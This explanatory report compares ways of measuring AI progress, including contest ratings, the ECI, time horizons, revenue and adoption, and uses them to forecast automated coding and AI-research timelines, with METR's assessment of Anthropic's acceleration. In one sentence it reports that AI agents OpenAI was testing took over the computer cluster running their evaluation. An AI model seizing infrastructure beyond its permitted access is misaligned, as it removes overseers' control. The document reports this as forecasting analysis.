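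Neither side's view fully fits AI companies' revenue. Patel had predicted that these companies would start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. By August 2026 they were already earning more than $100 billion, without any clear sign that models had learned to improve through experience at work. Continual learning evidently wasn't necessary to earn the first hundred billion, though it may still be necessary to earn trillions. Amodei's view that diffusion is fast fared better, but revenue jumped after better agents arrived, which suggests that many firms had been waiting for a more capable product.

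Their positions had moved closer by then. Patel told Amodei in February that he accepted diffusion as "a slight slowdown", and Amodei agreed that present systems fall well short of AGI. Byrnes still separated current systems from what he expects later. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, which took place after Claude Code's progress had surprised the interviewer, discusses brain-like AGI as a qualitatively different next generation of AI.

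The remaining dispute is mostly about how soon models will learn on the job, and how much of the economy can change before they do. Amodei guessed that within one to three years AI would match a video editor who had spent six months learning Patel's tastes. Patel could test that guess in his own business, which has no compliance department that could explain a delay.

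## Combining the measures in a forecast

A forecaster can't use any single measure to determine when AI will transform the economy. The table compares five measures.

| Measure | End of 2024 | August 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reported Codeforces rating | 2724 (o3) | 2724 (o3) | 3455 (Deep Think, February 2026) |
| Highest ECI score | About 142 (o1) | 150 (GPT-5) | 166 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
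| 50 percent time horizon | 40 minutes (o1) | 3 hours (GPT-5) | About a work week (November 2026) |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $6.5 billion | About $17 billion | $105 billion (August 2026) |
| US firms using AI | About 7% | About 10% | 22% (July 2026) |

The first column mixes o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released, with o1, which it was already selling. The $17 billion and the 7 percent are interpolated between the nearest published figures, assuming steady growth. OpenAI's run rate alone was $13 billion in August 2025, according to You and Bye. In the last column, the time horizon comes from a new set of tasks and the adoption figure from a broader survey question, so neither is strictly comparable with the earlier figures in its row.

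### Five series without a common unit

From the first column to the last, the rating rose by 27 percent and the index by 17 percent, while adoption roughly tripled, revenue grew 16-fold and the time horizon grew 60-fold. These figures depend on how people built the scales, so they do not show that AI improved slowly at contests and quickly at work.

Percentage changes in the index depend on the scale Epoch AI chose. If it had set its two reference models at 0 and 1 instead of 130 and 150, the same data would give o1 a score of 0.6 and GPT-6 Astra 1.8, and the record would have tripled. Contest ratings have the same problem. Deep Think's rating is 731 points, or 27 percent, higher than o3's, but that difference multiplies the odds of finishing ahead of any given opponent by 67.

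An hour is a fixed unit with a true zero, but the time horizon measures how long tasks take people, and it is unclear how much better a system has to be to complete a two-hour task instead of a one-hour one. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew by nine hours, three times as much as in the history of AI up to GPT-5. It doubled twice in that period, compared with five and a half times between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. The same progress can therefore look linear on a chart of ECI scores and exponential on a chart of time horizons in hours.

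There is no unit of general capability that represents the same amount of improvement in proofs, bookkeeping and animation, for both weak and strong systems. Dollars measure what customers spend, and adoption can't exceed 100 percent, so its growth must eventually slow however good the models become. Forecasters can still say that one system is better than another and extend each series in its own units. To predict when an event will happen, they also have to guess what value the series will have at that time.

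### Three anchors for one event

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, makes that guess for several measures at once. It forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, the group estimated the date using time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue as anchors.

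Time horizons were the original anchor. The group extends the trend until it reaches the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, but nobody knows how long that is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate or speed up. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, cut the 80 percent horizon he thought necessary from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, his estimate at the time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Together with faster measured progress, it moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

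The group gives the most weight to coding speed-up. Its simplest version of this anchor is

u = 1 + (u₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

where u is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, u₀ is the present value, t is the number of months from now, and d is the doubling time. A speed-up of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so only the part above 1 doubles. In August, Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

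The present speed-up is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of about 4 in April 2026, and starting from that figure brings the forecast date forward to the autumn of 2027. Starting from Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, which comes from METR's second trial with developers, delays it until the spring of 2030. The group still prefers to anchor on this measure because the speed-up an Automated Coder would provide is easier to estimate than its time horizon or its owner's revenue.

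For the revenue anchor, the group fits a curve relating the leading developer's revenue to the ECI, extends it, and guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is less directly related to coding than the other two measures are. It also depends on profit margins and how much computing capacity a developer reserves for customers.

The three anchors gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because two of the anchors use much of the same information. Epoch AI notes that the logarithm of METR's time horizon correlated closely with the ECI until METR's tasks became too easy.

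The forecasters also chose the inputs themselves. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Eli Lifland saw the output of the simple speed-up model before settling on his inputs.

### Ten times the revenue for 15 index points

Epoch AI has raised the hope that each further ECI point might translate into a certain amount of revenue. The AI Futures Project found a relation of this kind, in which the leading developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points:

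revenue multiple = 10^(ECI gain / 15)

From December 2025 to June 2026, the highest ECI score rose from 154.7 to 162.5, a gain of 7.8 points. For that gain, the formula gives a factor of 10^0.52, or about 3.3. You and Bye report that the two companies' combined run rate grew 3.5 times by August. The group used the leading developer's run rate alone, which grew 3.1 times, from OpenAI's $21 billion at the end of 2025 to Anthropic's $65 billion at the end of July.

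These matches only weakly confirm the relation. The group published it in August 2026, when most of these figures were already available, and a curve usually fits the data that suggested it. The ECI had also been rising by about 15 points a year, so tenfold per 15 points is nearly the same as tenfold per year. Any other measure that rose steadily over the same period, even one unrelated to sales, would have fitted about as well.

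Uncertainty in the index makes the test even easier to pass. Across the confidence interval for Claude Fable 5, which set the June record, the formula's predictions range from a doubling of revenue to a 5.5-fold increase.

The relation fits 2025 less well. The record rose by nearly 13 points that year, which implies a sevenfold increase, but OpenAI, then the leading developer, grew only about fourfold. The forecasters also don't apply the relation mechanically. They assumed Anthropic's revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year because they expected its tenfold growth to slow.

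### Choosing a measure for the question

No single measure suits every forecast. Someone worried about job losses needs to know which tasks AI completes and how much of the work people hand over to it. Revenue is a poor guide, since a firm may buy AI to produce more with the same staff. Epoch AI expects more labour-market disruption if AI moves from narrow tasks to messy, open-ended jobs. The share of workers who hand over whole tasks was still small in July, and a sharp rise in that share would be a more direct warning of job losses than another ten ECI points.

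A dangerous capability can matter before anyone buys it. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, discuss an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Nobody could have predicted this from sales or adoption surveys. Public harm can also lag behind capability. Epoch AI found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, although models had become much better at hacking.

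Developers may also withhold their strongest models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026 and used such models in its own research. These models had no customers, so they added nothing directly to revenue. If a company withheld a model because it was dangerous, the company's sales could stay flat even as its AI capability rose sharply.

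### AI research inside the laboratories

Automated AI research may appear first inside the companies that build the models, where it would not show up in sales. Epoch AI valued OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay, and found that this value had recently doubled about every month. This measures how much the researchers use agents, but not how much faster their research goes.

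Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In October, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that AI cannot yet automate AI research but will claim that it can.

METR examined Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks, starting in mid-August 2026. It estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

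Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could help others go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public August report had understated the acceleration, even though a company preparing to sell shares has a reason to exaggerate its progress.

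Naam offers other explanations. Much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration, but training compute is only one of those inputs.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling overall progress would require a much larger speed-up of researchers. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so algorithmic progress might have to go two to three times as fast. If it depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments, then

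algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing)

With the same computing, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff reported a similar speed-up of about 12 times, but developers have badly misjudged their own speed before. The range of four to nine also assumes that labour and computing have equal weight. If labour counted for two thirds, the range would be about three to five.

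Whether the acceleration continues depends on the parts of research that AI can't speed up. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. As with software releases, making half of the work 100 times faster only about doubles the overall pace. At 95 percent of the work, the same AI would make the whole nearly 17 times faster. A doubled pace could therefore be close to a ceiling or the beginning of something much larger. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

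### Different measures, different dates

METR's findings changed several forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 at less than 4 percent. Unless METR's estimate is too high, agreement among the three anchors had evidently not made the model reliable.

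They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give different dates, which the table lists alongside two earlier forecasts.

| Forecast | Main evidence | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Time horizons | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
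| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Staff reports of labour speed-up | Superhuman AI Researcher | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Automation levels at Anthropic | Superhuman AI Researcher | Late 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Their model, matched to METR's estimate | Superhuman AI Researcher | February 2027 |
| Erdil, 2025 | Abilities still missing | AI able to do everything a remote worker does | About 2045 |

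The forecasts differ partly because they predict different events. A company could automate its own research before AI could do every remote job. Mowshowitz accepts much of the same evidence as Lifland and colleagues, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

The choice of measure can affect a forecast even when the event is the same. Suppose the event is AI completing a month of human work, about 167 hours, with 80 percent reliability. Naam's comparison implies a horizon of nearly nine hours for OpenAI's models on METR's scale, but 16 minutes on OpenAI's real work.

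| Starting point in October 2026 | Doubling time | Date for a month of work |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 9 hours, METR's scale | 4 months | Early 2028 |
| 16 minutes, OpenAI's real work | 4 months | Late 2029 |
| 16 minutes, OpenAI's real work | About 2 years | Mid-2040s |

The 33-fold difference in starting points delays the date by less than two years, but the doubling time affects it far more. The two-year doubling time is based on a rough rise from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, and a small error in either number would change it greatly. At 50 percent reliability, the doubling time in the same OpenAI data is about five months, which would mean reaching a month of work in 2029. Further monthly figures from OpenAI would narrow this range of dates more than another record on a contest benchmark would.
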